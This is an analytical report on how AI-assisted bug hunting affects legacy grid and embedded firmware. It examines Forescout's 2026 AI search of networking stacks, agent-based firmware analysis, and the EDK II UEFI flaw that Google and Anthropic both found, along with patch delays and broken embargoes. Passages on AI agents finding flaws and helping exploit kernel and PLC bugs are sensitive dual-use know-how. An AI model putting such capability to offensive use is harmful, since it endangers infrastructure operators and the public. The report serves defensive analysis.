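# AI-Assisted Vulnerability Discovery and the Risk to Legacy Embedded and Grid Firmware

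## Embedded and grid firmware and why its flaws stay open

A protective relay is a small computer in an electrical substation. It measures the current and voltage on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings indicate a fault, such as a fallen tree touching the wires. The relay runs on firmware, the software built into a device to control its hardware. Makers often supply firmware only in compiled form, so the relay's owner cannot easily read or correct the code.

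Utilities keep relays for decades. In *The Useful Life of Microprocessor-Based Relays*, Haas, Leoni and colleagues (2019) studied a transmission relay that their employer, the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, had designed for 20 years of service. They concluded that after 25 years it had still not reached the end of its useful life. At two utilities that supplied data, about 75 percent of the relays more than 20 years old were still in use. Schweitzer has an interest in showing that its products last, but a survey of North American utilities, summarised in T&D World's *Research Study* (2019), also suggests that relays stay in service for a long time. Respondents guessed that on average 44 percent of their relays had been in service for more than 15 years.

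A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or design that an attacker could use. Finding one in embedded code used to be slow, specialist work. In November 2026 the security firm Forescout announced that its researchers, working with an AI tool, had found 99 flaws in 90 hours in networking software that many embedded devices share. They estimated that the same work would have taken nine months without the tool, according to Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. The estimate is Forescout's own, and the firm sells protection for such devices, but the figure is plausible given the pace of an earlier project. That project, which Forescout also led, took 18 months to find nearly 100 flaws in more than a dozen similar pieces of software, according to SecurityWeek's *Nearly 100 TCP/IP Stack Vulnerabilities Found During 18-Month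 Research Project*.

AI can now search firmware for flaws in days, but the equipment running it stays in place for decades. The danger depends on how long a fix takes to reach the equipment, which devices an attacker can reach in the meantime, and whether damage at one site would spread to others.

### Where firmware sits in a grid

Relays are operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes OT in layers. The lowest layer is the machinery that touches the physical process, such as sensors and motors. The next layer is the controllers, which read the sensors and drive the machinery under strict time limits. The control-room systems sit above the controllers and let people monitor and control the whole system.

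Most grid firmware of concern is in the controller layer. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as pumps and breakers. A remote terminal unit (RTU) links substation or plant equipment to a distant control centre, passing measurements up and commands down. Gateways translate between old and new equipment. One common type is a converter that connects machines that use serial cables to modern networks. Utilities and manufacturers use these converters widely, and Forescout's 2026 press release *BRIDGE:BREAK* announced 22 new flaws in them.

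Two other kinds of device, smart meters and solar inverters, are installed outside the utility's own sites. Smart meters measure a customer's electricity use, and many can also disconnect the supply on a remote command. Solar inverters convert direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by the grid, and often stay connected to their manufacturer's online service. Many inverters belong to householders and small businesses, so a utility cannot simply send a technician to update them.

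The maker of any of these devices has usually written only part of its code. The rest consists of upstream components, which are libraries or code bases that many manufacturers build into their products. A typical one is the TCP/IP stack, the software that handles every message arriving over a network. *AMNESIA:33*, a 2020 Forescout study by dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues, cites an industry survey in which 88 percent of embedded projects reused existing source code. The researchers found 33 flaws in four open-source stacks and estimated that these affected more than 150 vendors and millions of devices.

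### From a coding mistake to an installed fix

A flaw in shared code passes through seven steps before a particular relay is safe from it. A programmer introduces it, somebody finds it, the finder reports it, the upstream project fixes it, the product maker rebuilds its firmware, the maker and the utility test the new version, and a technician installs it.

The flaws are often old. Dos Santos and colleagues examined seven stacks, most of them close to twenty years old, and cite a survey which found that embedded developers spend 4 percent of design time on security and privacy assessments. An error from 2002 can easily be inside a product that was designed in 2012 and installed by a utility in 2018. The error is a zero-day until the people who could fix it learn of it, and for as long as no fix exists. Faster search helps anyone looking for it, whether the maker, an outside researcher or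 an attacker.

People who find a flaw normally follow coordinated disclosure, which means they privately tell those who can fix it and publish later. The private period is called the embargo. This can be simple when there is one product and one maker, but with a shared component the finder first has to work out who uses it. For *AMNESIA:33*, Forescout needed four coordinating bodies in the United States, Germany and Japan to help contact the vendors. Vendors also do not always respond promptly. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) says that suppliers of robots and industrial equipment fail to react to reported findings in good time. The paper comes from the developers of an AI security agent and offers that agent as part of the remedy, which is a reason for some caution, though the later steps show similar delays.

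An upstream fix can come quickly if someone still maintains the code. After a severe flaw was disclosed in 2021 in Log4j, a small logging utility used in a vast number of business systems and consumer devices, its volunteer team released a first patch within two weeks, then a second and third as people uncovered more gaps (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022, *Systemic Cyber Risk*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). Embedded components often lack this support. Of the stacks in *AMNESIA:33*, one had ceased development as a standalone project by 2020, and the company that created another no longer supported the version still in development.

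A fix to a library doesn't protect a relay until the relay's maker builds new firmware with it, and this step causes long delays. The maker may not know that its product uses the library. It may have bought a chip or module with the code already inside, or copied the code years ago and altered it, so that the upstream fix no longer fits. Dos Santos (2020), in *How Embedded TCP/IP Stacks Breed Critical Vulnerabilities*, pointed to the lack of a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, and warned that fixes to the core code might never reach every manufacturer's firmware.

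The best numbers for this step come from consumer and office devices and are a few years old. *Evaluating the Future Device Security Risk Indicator for Hundreds of IoT Devices* (2022) analyzed the release notes of Axis, which makes network cameras. Axis took an average of about 953 days to patch a registered vulnerability, and the longest case took 6,017 days, or about 16.5 years. *AutoFirm* (2024) compared the release dates of firmware for connected devices with the dates on which flaws in its libraries became public. Manufacturers kept shipping insecure versions after disclosure, some for much longer than others. The 953-day average can't be applied to relays, whose makers have different customers and rules, but cameras are easier to update than substation equipment.

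Sometimes there is no fix. Dragos (2026), which sells industrial security services, reported that 26 percent of the advisories it reviewed for 2025 had no patch or other mitigation from the vendor. A vendor may have gone out of business or ended support for a model that its customers still use.

The next step is testing, which utilities have good reason to insist on. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), advises both the vendor and the user to test an update thoroughly, and notes that the system may need to be validated again afterwards. NERC's *ICCP Communication Failure Due to Firewall Patch Update* (2016) describes how a grid operator lost a communication link between control centres after patching a firewall. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, noted that the operator had no offline copy of the system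 on which to try the patch first. In a later NERC case, retold by the security vendor Tripwire, staff sent an untested update to both control centres at the same time and lost the function that automatically balances generation. Neither case involved relay firmware, but an engineer who remembers them will be cautious about loading new code into the device that protects a transmission line. WECC, the reliability body for the western North American grid, lists firmware management among the practices that limit incorrect operations by protection systems.

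Installation then has to fit around the physical process, and NIST observes that OT operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Some components are in remote places that are hard to reach, and sometimes only one vendor can service them. NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for IT. One utility in the study by Haas and colleagues tests its relays every 12 years and plans to replace them at about 24. It could load new firmware in between, but each update would add work on a device that otherwise needs almost none.

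The exposure window is the time between when attackers could first use a flaw and when a given device is fixed or shielded. A publicly known flaw, or n-day, stays usable on every device that nobody has updated. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* gives a median of 24 days in 2025 between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the release of a public exploit, which is working code or a procedure for using the flaw. This median can only cover flaws for which somebody published an exploit. For those flaws, 24 days is less time than many utilities need to arrange an outage for the update.

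Owners who cannot patch a flaw look for another way to block attacks on it, but often find little guidance. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) had eight analysts review nearly 1,400 entries in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Only 13.4 percent of the entries came with a specific, usable alternative to patching. The vendor's notice offered no workaround for 70.4 percent, and 11.3 percent had no notice.

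The same study also gives a reason to be cautious about large counts of flaws. As of 2025, finders published over 40,000 vulnerabilities a year, but attackers were confirmed to have used only about 200 a year. Huff and colleagues estimate that 65.4 percent of the catalogue could plausibly appear in OT environments, but they used a language model to sort the products, and only two entries fell under industrial control software proper. The rest were mostly products such as Windows, browsers and firewalls, which industrial sites use alongside their controllers. Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of its review of 2025, likewise rates 3 percent of vulnerabilities as needing immediate action, 71 percent as able to wait for the next maintenance period or for other controls, and 27 percent as needing no remedy. Of a hundred new flaws in a networking stack, only a handful may therefore matter to a grid,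 though somebody has to work out which ones.

### Devices that are insecure by design

An attacker can take control of many older devices with only a connection, without finding a flaw. Rodda and Mavroudis explain that Modbus, a protocol common in energy and manufacturing, has no authentication or encryption. A PLC that receives a valid Modbus command carries it out, whoever sent it. Engineers call such a device "insecure by design" because its firmware is working as its makers intended, and there may be no coding mistake to find or patch.

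Secure versions of industrial protocols have been available "for over two decades", according to February 2026 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted by MeriTalk. CISA interviewed owners and operators to learn why so few use them and found that the obstacles were cost, complexity and operational risk, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Some owners instead put a gateway in front of the old equipment to authenticate and protect its traffic. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that messages beyond the gateway's coverage stay unprotected.

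An attacker who can already reach an unauthenticated controller gains little from using AI to find a new flaw in it, but much more from finding one in whatever stands in the way, such as a firewall, a remote-access server or a gateway. Rodda and Mavroudis describe the usual defence as a "walled garden", in which the owner guards the perimeter because changing the equipment inside would cost too much. Anyone who gets through the perimeter then finds defenceless devices. Flaws in the controllers still matter where the protocol does check identity, or where an attacker wants to do something that ordinary commands do not allow, such as replacing the firmware.

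Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 OT devices reachable from the public internet in 2025, many of them running firmware with critical flaws that had been public for years. Most of these devices could not affect a power grid. The count includes building-automation and marine navigation equipment, as well as an uncertain number of honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers.

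### What would make the risk systemic

Forscey and colleagues define systemic cyber risk as the danger that a single digital fault will spread from its first victims and cause catastrophic damage to a whole country or beyond. They add that no definition is widely accepted because each institution has a different system in mind. The European Systemic Risk Board focuses on financial-sector incidents that threaten serious harm to the EU's internal market and the real economy, while CISA focuses on critical risks to the security and economy of the United States. In 2017, the insurer AIG defined it as any cyber event that could affect many companies at once, which would include a widespread but harmless outage.

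Forscey and colleagues distinguish two ways a failure can grow. In a contagion, identical copies of a component fail together or in quick succession. In a chain reaction, one failure stops the organisations that depend on the failed part, then the organisations that depend on those. Shared firmware is an obvious route for contagion. A power grid is an obvious route for chain reactions, because losing one line shifts its load onto others and because water, telephones and transport all need electricity. The worrying case for grids is a hybrid, in which a contagion among devices sets off several chain reactions at once.

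Scheuermann, in *Cyber Risks, Systemic Risks, and Cyber Insurance*, adds speed to the definition. The network must consist of similar, interdependent parts, adverse events must be able to cascade through them, and the cascade must spread faster than anyone can contain it. He concludes that only some cyber risks qualify. Forscey and colleagues also stress intelligent opponents, who can look for weak points and choose when to attack, although they judged in 2022 that most adversaries had not yet shown that they intended to cause harm on this scale. By then, no cyber event had come close to causing as much damage as the 2008 financial crisis.

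For firmware, these accounts reduce to four conditions. Each is necessary, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for the absence of another.

1. Many devices share the same flaw. The number of affected products matters less than how much generation, load or protection depends on them, and a library in 150 products may be in use in only a few substations.

2. Attackers can reach those devices, either directly over the internet or through an office network, a vendor's remote connection or a central update service. A flaw in an isolated relay counts for little until somebody finds a path to it.

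3. Attackers are able and willing to use the flaw at many sites at once. They need a dependable exploit for each version of the product, and a motive to cause disruption openly, when many of them would rather steal, extort or remain hidden. CISA and its partners warned in a January 2025 guide that attackers who compromise OT tend to target particular products rather than particular organisations, which favours reuse across many victims.

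4. The physical effects spread faster than operators recover. Grids have reserves, manual controls and protection against ordinary equipment failures, so ten thousand disabled devices could amount to a long repair job or to a regional blackout, depending on where they are and what they do when they fail.

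## The search of ten networking stacks: what 99 flaws cost to find

A TCP/IP stack, the software that handles a device's network messages, splits outgoing data into packets, reassembles incoming packets and tracks open connections. It has to handle each packet before the device can check who sent it. Anyone who can send the device a message may therefore be able to exploit a flaw in the stack, even if the device requires a password for commands.

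Device makers usually get their networking stack with the operating system they license. VxWorks, an operating system for industrial, medical and other embedded devices, came with a stack called IPnet. In 2019 the security firm Armis announced 11 flaws in IPnet that affected every version of VxWorks since 6.5. Armis, quoted in MITRE's *Exploitable System Network Stack Component*, said that more than 2 billion devices used VxWorks, though that total includes any running versions too old to have the flaws. One stack can also end up in several operating systems. *To C or not to C*, a set of slides from the Dutch software company Tweede golf, lists a small stack called uIP in both FreeRTOS and Contiki, two operating systems for small devices.

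Forescout began looking for flaws in these stacks in May 2020, while it was working with another security firm, JSOF, on a set of flaws called Ripple20. Its researchers suspected that other stacks contained similar mistakes, and their search became Project Memoria. Forescout's *Project Memoria* describes the project's phases, which ran until November 2021. *AMNESIA:33* covered 33 flaws, NUMBER:JACK and NAME:WRECK nine each, *INFRA:HALT* 14 and NUCLEUS:13 another 13. These add up to 78, but Forescout also counts Ripple20, which brings the usual total to nearly 100. According to Tweede golf's slides, the project's findings affected more than 500 vendors, 250,000 products and 3 billion devices. Most of those devices are unrelated to power grids. SecurityWeek listed the most common types as printers, internet telephones, industrial controllers, storage systems and networking equipment.

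### What the AI system found

In 2026 Forescout returned to networking stacks to see what flaws generally available AI models could find on a small budget. It published the results on 12 November as *Finding Critical Infrastructure Bugs with Off-the-Shelf AI*. The ten stacks included both open-source code and compiled software whose source was unavailable, and seven came from Forescout's earlier research, according to Geller.

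*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a search in three stages. First, conventional code scanners flagged patterns that could indicate a flaw, using 32 rules that the research team had drawn from records of earlier investigations and refined by hand. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out their own steps, then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit the suspect code. Forescout built these agents on Anthropic's Claude models. Finally, the system tried to run the software and confirm the flaw with a test, and researchers could step in to guide it.

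The automated stages produced 362 initial findings. Removing duplicates left 312 candidates, and testing and review confirmed 99 of them, or about 32 percent. The other 68 percent were either not real flaws or could not be confirmed. Sending all 312 to a vendor would have wasted much of the vendor's time.

Of the 99 confirmed flaws, 66 were new. Forescout rated 52 percent of the new ones, or about 34, as high or critical severity. A severity rating reflects how much harm a flaw could do to the affected software and how easily an attacker could exploit it. It mostly doesn't reflect what the device controls, which could be a circuit breaker or a thermostat.

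The system rediscovered only 40 percent of the flaws that people had already found in these stacks, according to Sugue (2026) in *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours*. If the 33 confirmed flaws that were not new make up that 40 percent, the stacks contained about 82 known flaws and the system missed about 50.

That 40 percent allows a rough estimate of how many flaws are still hidden. If the system finds unknown flaws at the same rate as known ones, its 66 new flaws are 40 percent of about 165, which leaves about 100 that neither people nor the system have found. The true number could easily be higher, because the scanning rules came from past flaws and probably suited those better than unfamiliar ones. It could also be lower, if AI is especially good at finding the mistakes people overlook. Either way, one search doesn't show that a stack is free of flaws, and an attacker who runs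 a different search may find some that Forescout did not report.

### The cost of each flaw

Automated inspection of the code cost $935. The estimated cost of the tests that ran the software brought the total bill for the models to between $1,200 and $2,300. Sugue gives an average of $2.58 per finding, which is the $935 divided by all 362 initial findings. Almost three quarters of those were duplicates or were rejected on review, so that average understates the cost of finding a flaw. The full model bill works out to $12 to $23 for each of the 99 confirmed flaws, or $18 to $35 for each of the 66 new ones.

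People's time cost much more than the model. Automated analysis took about 10 hours. Validation took about 80, or about 15 minutes for each of the 312 candidates and about 73 minutes for each new flaw confirmed. The table adds the cost of the validation time to the model bill at three assumed rates of pay, including overheads. It assumes one person worked all 80 hours, so its estimates are too high if software ran unattended for some of that time and too low if several people worked at once.

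| Assumed cost of a researcher's hour | Total cost | Per confirmed flaw | Per new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (models only) | $1,200–2,300 | $12–23 | $18–35 |
| $50 | $5,200–6,300 | $53–64 | $79–95 |
| $100 | $9,200–10,300 | $93–104 | $139–156 |
| $200 | $17,200–18,300 | $174–185 | $261–277 |

At $100 an hour, the researcher's time accounts for 78 to 87 percent of the total cost. If the models were free, finding a new flaw would still cost about $121. Better automatic validation would save far more by cutting the hours people spend on false positives.

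None of these figures include the cost of building the system. Pogorelec notes that the team also wrote the scanning rules, prepared environments in which the software could run and refined the agents' instructions. If that took one person three months (a guess for illustration), at 160 hours a month and $100 an hour, it would add $48,000 and raise the cost of each new flaw to about $875. Forescout would pay this only once, so each further stack it searches with the same system would bring the average down.

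Even $875 is a low cost for finding a flaw that may be in dozens of manufacturers' products. A criminal group or a small state could afford the whole search, as could most makers of industrial equipment.

### The comparison with nine months of manual work

Forescout compares its 90 hours with nine months of manual code analysis during Project Memoria. For one person working full time, nine months is about 1,440 hours, or 16 times as long. If several people worked throughout those months, the saving in labour was larger.

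The comparison favours the AI system, mostly because the 2026 team started with knowledge that the Memoria researchers had to work out. Those researchers had to learn which kinds of mistake recur in networking stacks, and the 2026 team turned that knowledge into scanning rules. The team also already knew seven of the ten stacks, which presumably helped it set up the software and recognise real flaws. Some of the work done in the nine months therefore made the 90-hour search possible.

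It is also unclear how many flaws the nine months of manual analysis produced. Slides by dos Santos (2023) describe Memoria's method as combining manual analysis with fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see what makes it crash, so some of the earlier flaws may have come from fuzzing. Memoria also covered 14 stacks, four more than the new study.

However, familiar targets made the task harder in one way. Experts had already searched seven of the stacks and reported what they found, so the easiest flaws in them should already have been known. Finding new flaws in those seven would be impressive, but any found in the other three might only show that nobody had looked carefully before. The total of 66 is not broken down by group.

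Including the time spent building the system is unlikely to reverse the result. The system saved about 1,350 hours compared with one person working for nine months, so building it would have had to take one person more than eight months to cancel out the time saved on its first use. It would not need to be built again for a second use. The speed-up is probably less than 16 times for a team that starts from nothing, but could be more for a team that already has a working system and moves on to similar code.

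Forescout's commercial interest is also relevant to the comparison. Its chief executive, Barry Mainz, responded to the study by saying that containing risk "must be the priority" over patching, and the firm sells products for containing risk. His advice is reasonable for equipment that nobody can patch, but the case for it would have been weaker if finding the flaws had been slower or more expensive.

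### Who can fix the new flaws

Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to vendors and maintainers. The other 12 may be in code that nobody maintains, or in old versions of code that the supplier has since fixed.

Siemens has identified affected building automation controllers in three product lines, APOGEE, Desigo and TALON. Other vendors were still investigating in mid-November. These controllers run systems such as heating and ventilation, so the first confirmed products are not grid equipment. Siemens may have identified them quickly because it knows this kind of software well. It supplies its own stack, Nucleus, in which Forescout found the 13 flaws known as NUCLEUS:13.

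Pogorelec reports that some of the flaws affect discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them. A patch for these products may never arrive, as Sugue points out, and owners can only limit who can reach the device. Forescout advises keeping unsupported equipment in a tightly controlled part of the network. Owners first have to know that their equipment contains the affected stack, and a vendor that has closed down will not notify them.

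Even an active supplier sometimes resorts to silent patching, which means correcting a flaw in a new version of a product without announcing that older versions are unsafe. The supplier avoids embarrassment and may believe it is keeping the flaw from attackers. But a device maker that built its firmware on an older version sees no urgent reason to update, and a utility's security software has no CVE number to match against its inventory.

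Cheap AI search makes silent patching more dangerous. The flaw remains in every product built on the older code, and anyone who searches that code may find it. Keeping quiet about a fix offered some protection when the search took a specialist months, but it offers much less now that finding a flaw costs about a hundred dollars. Silent patching also makes a count of "previously unknown" flaws harder to interpret, because a flaw the supplier fixed years ago may be missing from public records.

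The aftermath of Memoria gives some idea of what will happen to the new flaws. Two years after the project's first disclosure, Forescout counted the devices running the vulnerable services that it could still see on the internet. The count had fallen in some cases and risen in others, according to CIO World Asia (2022). Better scanning can raise such counts, so an increase does not prove that owners were installing more vulnerable equipment. But if patches had spread quickly, the counts should have fallen in every case. Memoria drew wide publicity and released its findings in phases over about a year, whereas the 2026 study added 66 flaws at once, and other people can now produce similar batches.

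### How far the result carries to compiled firmware

Open-source stacks are easier to search than the compiled firmware in most relays and controllers, because compilation turns the programmer's text into machine instructions and often discards the names and comments that explain what the code is for. Skilled people can still work out what compiled code does. Forescout's *INFRA:HALT* describes 14 flaws that researchers found in NicheStack, a closed-source product, before language models were much help. But the work is slow, which has given some protection to equipment with secret source code.

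Forescout's figures suggest that AI has weakened this protection without removing it. Analysing compiled targets cost roughly six times as much as analysing source code and took twice as long. At six times the whole $935 inspection bill, ten compiled stacks would cost about $5,600, or $560 each. That is an upper estimate, because the $935 already includes some compiled code. Most organisations that would want to search a relay's firmware could easily pay ten times that sum.

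Model costs are therefore a small obstacle, and validation is probably a larger one. A researcher can run a networking stack on an ordinary computer with some preparation. Complete controller firmware depends on particular chips, sensors and timing, and may not start without them, in which case the researcher has to emulate the hardware in software or buy the device. Without a working test, a plausible but mistaken candidate is hard to tell from a real flaw, and two thirds of Forescout's candidates were not confirmed.

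Two academic papers examined harder targets than a single stack. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called FirmHive on whole firmware images from a public collection of real firmware that other researchers had already used to compare their tools. FirmHive divides the search among many AI agents. It identified 1,802 vulnerabilities, about 1.5 times as many as the best conventional tools. Its precision was 71 percent, meaning that roughly three in ten of its reports were wrong.

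Simpler arrangements of agents did much worse on the same task. FirmHive produced about 5.6 times as many alerts per firmware image as the AI systems Zhang and colleagues compared it with. A single agent tended to lose facts it had found earlier, while agents working in parallel covered more files but failed to trace flaws that ran across several of them. Results in 2025 evidently depended heavily on how people organised a model's work, as well as on the model's capability.

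Results from that collection may not transfer to grid equipment. Its images contain hundreds or thousands of separate files, including web pages, scripts and settings, which give an agent many readable clues. Many relays and controllers run one large compiled program on a small real-time operating system and have few such files. FirmHive's 71 percent also can't be compared directly with the 32 percent of Forescout's candidates that survived, because the two teams searched different code and had different standards for a confirmed flaw. The paper does show that agents can search whole firmware images for flaws without expert-written rules.

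Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, give a better idea of where people are still needed. They used general-purpose models on a range of software, including firmware, operating systems and closed-source drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware. In the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on devices from servers to phones, they found around 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the underlying bugs had received CVE numbers by the time they wrote. One flaw had survived over four years of continuous automated testing and repeated code review. The agent worked out its cause in several hours without human effort, after many failed attempts.

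Their agents also found a reproducible flaw in a closed-source Apple driver. Once, when the researchers forgot to start the program the agent was supposed to use to read compiled code, it used a cruder tool and still found problems. Bajaj and colleagues nonetheless say that better tools for reading compiled code can improve an agent's results. Checking each suspected flaw by running the software significantly reduced false reports.

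Human help mattered most when Bajaj and colleagues tried to turn the four-year-old Linux flaw into an exploit. The agent spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's defences. A human expert then suggested a way around it and corrected some of the agent's later choices, and the agent completed the remaining steps. They conclude that exploiting complex flaws in a well-defended kernel still requires human expertise at critical points. They add that an AI system had recently exploited, by itself, a flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, and attribute this partly to FreeBSD's weaker default protection.

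Old embedded firmware often lacks the defences that stopped the agent on Linux, so an attacker may need less expert help to exploit it. But Linux developers have excellent tools for running and inspecting their kernel, while a researcher with a relay may see only that the device has stopped responding. Forescout's industrial test went less smoothly than its stack search. Adapting an exploit from one WAGO controller to another took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended with a disabled device, according to *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026). The models are improving quickly. Bajaj and colleagues did most of their work with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic had released newer models by the time their paper appeared in October 2026.

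Dos Santos, who leads Forescout's research, said in ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* that finding flaws used to take very specialised knowledge and now takes less. He was speaking after Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of a model that is particularly good at finding flaws. The stack study supports him only in part. It shows that specialists can now do months of work in about two weeks, but the people who wrote the study's rules and checked its candidates had years of experience with this kind of software. Dos Santos himself said that AI "did not eliminate the need for expert vulnerability researchers." A beginner with the same models and $2,300 would probably have found fewer real flaws and had more trouble recognising them, though the study didn't test this.

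## The EDK II server firmware flaw found twice

Forescout's study showed how cheaply one team could find flaws in shared code, but not whether other teams would find the same ones. If they would, keeping a flaw secret protects the code's users only briefly. In 2026, Google and Anthropic each used AI to examine the code behind ordinary server firmware and found the same flaw about four months apart.

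Most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware, the software that runs first when a modern computer starts, from an open-source project called EDK II. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), when a server loads its operating system over a network, an attacker on that network can use the EDK II flaw, CVE-2026-97631, to stop the server from starting or, if they know the exact firmware build, to run code on it. Google used the flaw in one lab to get past Secure Boot, the check that should reject unapproved operating systems. Krčmář points out in *Šestnáct let stará chyba v UEFI umožňuje spuštění kódu* that machines that start only from their own disks are not exposed.

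The flaw is in server firmware, not grid firmware. Most relays, RTUs and PLCs boot from simpler code written for their own chips. A utility may still own affected machines, because control rooms run on servers and some substation computers are rugged PCs. But the example is useful here mainly because the fix has to pass through the same steps as a relay fix, from upstream project to product maker to owner.

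### From April 2008 to the first vendor updates

Google and Anthropic both trace the mistake to April 2008. Early news coverage called it 16 years old, counting from November 2010, when the faulty code spread to a newer part of the same package.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 using a review system built on its Gemini models. The system cross-checks suspected flaws, filters out duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the code, all before an engineer sees the result. This automates some of the checking that took up most of Forescout's 90 hours. Google's engineers then built the demonstration against Secure Boot.

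Anthropic's unreleased research model found the flaw in early September from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools to guide it. The model also wrote a fix, tests for the fix, versions of it for older releases and rules for detecting attacks. The Hacker News says Anthropic's researchers verified all of these before sending the fix to the maintainers. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, refined the fix and merged it into the main code on 15 October. It published an advisory on 22 October and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity.

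Server updates began to arrive in November. HPE's fixed firmware for several server lines is dated 11 to 13 November, about four weeks after the merge. Supermicro is issuing fixes model by model and offers many for older boards only "by request", according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). AMD refers customers to their hardware manufacturers.

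TianoCore's records could mislead a manufacturer that relies on them. The project included the fix in its stable release in late November, but the release notes don't mention the flaw, so a manufacturer that reads only the notes wouldn't learn that the release fixes it. Reyes (2026) noticed in *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot* that the advisory still described the patched version as "Not patched currently today" in early December.

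Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. According to ThreatRoundup, the company estimates that critical UEFI fixes generally take 6 to 12 months or more. If that estimate is counted from the merge, many servers would stay vulnerable until between April and October 2027, and some for longer.

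Exploit code reportedly appeared much sooner. By 2 December, less than six weeks after the advisory, ThreatRoundup listed three public repositories said to contain it, though it adds that fake exploits are common. Nobody had reported a real attack. A forecasting service put the chance of an attack in the next 30 days at 1.7 percent, which seems reasonable for a flaw that an attacker can use only from nearby and during the seconds or minutes when a machine is starting over the network.

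### Servers compared with grid equipment

Conditions for fixing this flaw were unusually good. The main vendors are large and still in business, data centres restart machines routinely, and an AI company supplied a tested patch. If a fix still takes 6 to 12 months under those conditions, a relay fix will probably take longer, because the relay's owner may have to arrange an outage and send a technician. The libIEC61850 library, which substation products use, provides more direct evidence on that delay.

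The case is weaker evidence of how easily AI can find flaws in relays, because Anthropic's model had access to the source code, which relay makers rarely publish. An outsider would have to work from compiled firmware, which costs several times as much by Forescout's figures, so fewer outsiders would try.

The flaw is also poorly suited to a systemic attack. A very large number of machines share it, but an attacker has to get onto each local network and be there when a machine starts. Someone with that much access to a utility's control network would often have easier ways to attack it.

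### Why nobody had caught it

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that maintainers had revised this code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had tested it. In January 2024 the security firm Quarkslab published PixieFail, a set of nine flaws in the package's networking code, some of which could let an attacker run code remotely. The fuzzing projects that followed also missed the 2008 mistake.

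The flaw is a small calculation error that ordinary use doesn't expose. Servers could boot over a network for 18 years without a crash that anyone would investigate. Programmers who revise old code tend to concentrate on what they are changing and trust the lines around it. Fuzzing helps only if somebody connects the right code to the fuzzer, which is awkward for a firmware driver designed to run while the computer is still booting.

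When the AI systems found the flaw, the package had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026, TianoCore ranked it as the most urgent of its unmaintained packages. The lack of a maintainer helps explain why PixieFail didn't prompt anyone to reread the whole package, though not why the flaw survived the 15 years before mid-2023. It also made a ready-written patch from outside more valuable.

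Anthropic says its model found the flaw by considering an abnormal case that human reviewers tend to overlook. This is plausible, and Google's result supports it, because Google's model also succeeded where people had failed. But both companies sell AI models, and two successes do not show how many similar flaws the models missed.

### How the embargo broke

The finders and vendors had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027. Kershaw (2026) recounts in *This Week In Security* that AMI, a company that supplies UEFI firmware to computer makers, then published the fix in a pull request, a public proposal to change the code. Because a reader who understands such a fix can work out the flaw it corrects, the flaw became public at least ten weeks ahead of schedule.

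Those ten weeks mattered to manufacturers. HPE's builds came about three weeks after the advisory, so it could have had them ready well before January. Server owners would have gained less, because they cannot install an update before the vendor releases it, and Anthropic's estimate suggests that many would still have been waiting in mid-2027.

Firmware embargoes are fragile because many organisations have to know about a flaw before it is made public. This one involved AMI, Insyde, Intel, AMD, Dell and Supermicro. Akrites, a Linux Foundation and OpenSSF programme for handling reports of flaws found by AI, coordinated the disclosure. Suppose 30 organisations know about a flaw and each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. A flaw in grid equipment could involve as many organisations if the finder wanted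 to warn utilities as well as manufacturers.

Embargoes also broke before AI could find flaws. In 2018 the six-month embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, ended six days early. Kershaw counts at least two other broken embargoes in a single week of October 2026, one on a flaw in the PHP programming language and one on flaws in the Linux kernel. Leaks are more dangerous now because AI tools have cut the time from published details to a working exploit to hours.

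After the PHP leak, researchers and vendors competed to reproduce the flaw and publish first. Akamai, which sells protection for websites, complained that somebody had published a reconstruction before a patch existed. It wants companies to distribute protections first and publish their analysis after the official advisory. That order benefits both Akamai and owners who cannot patch quickly.

The title of Google's technical analysis of the EDK II flaw refers to "the new reality of firmware embargoes", which suggests that the company no longer expects long embargoes to hold. According to ThreatRoundup, TianoCore's maintainers now argue that secrecy gains little when somebody else's AI can cheaply find the same flaw. Anthropic also sees the double discovery as a warning that others with similar tools could have found the flaw first.

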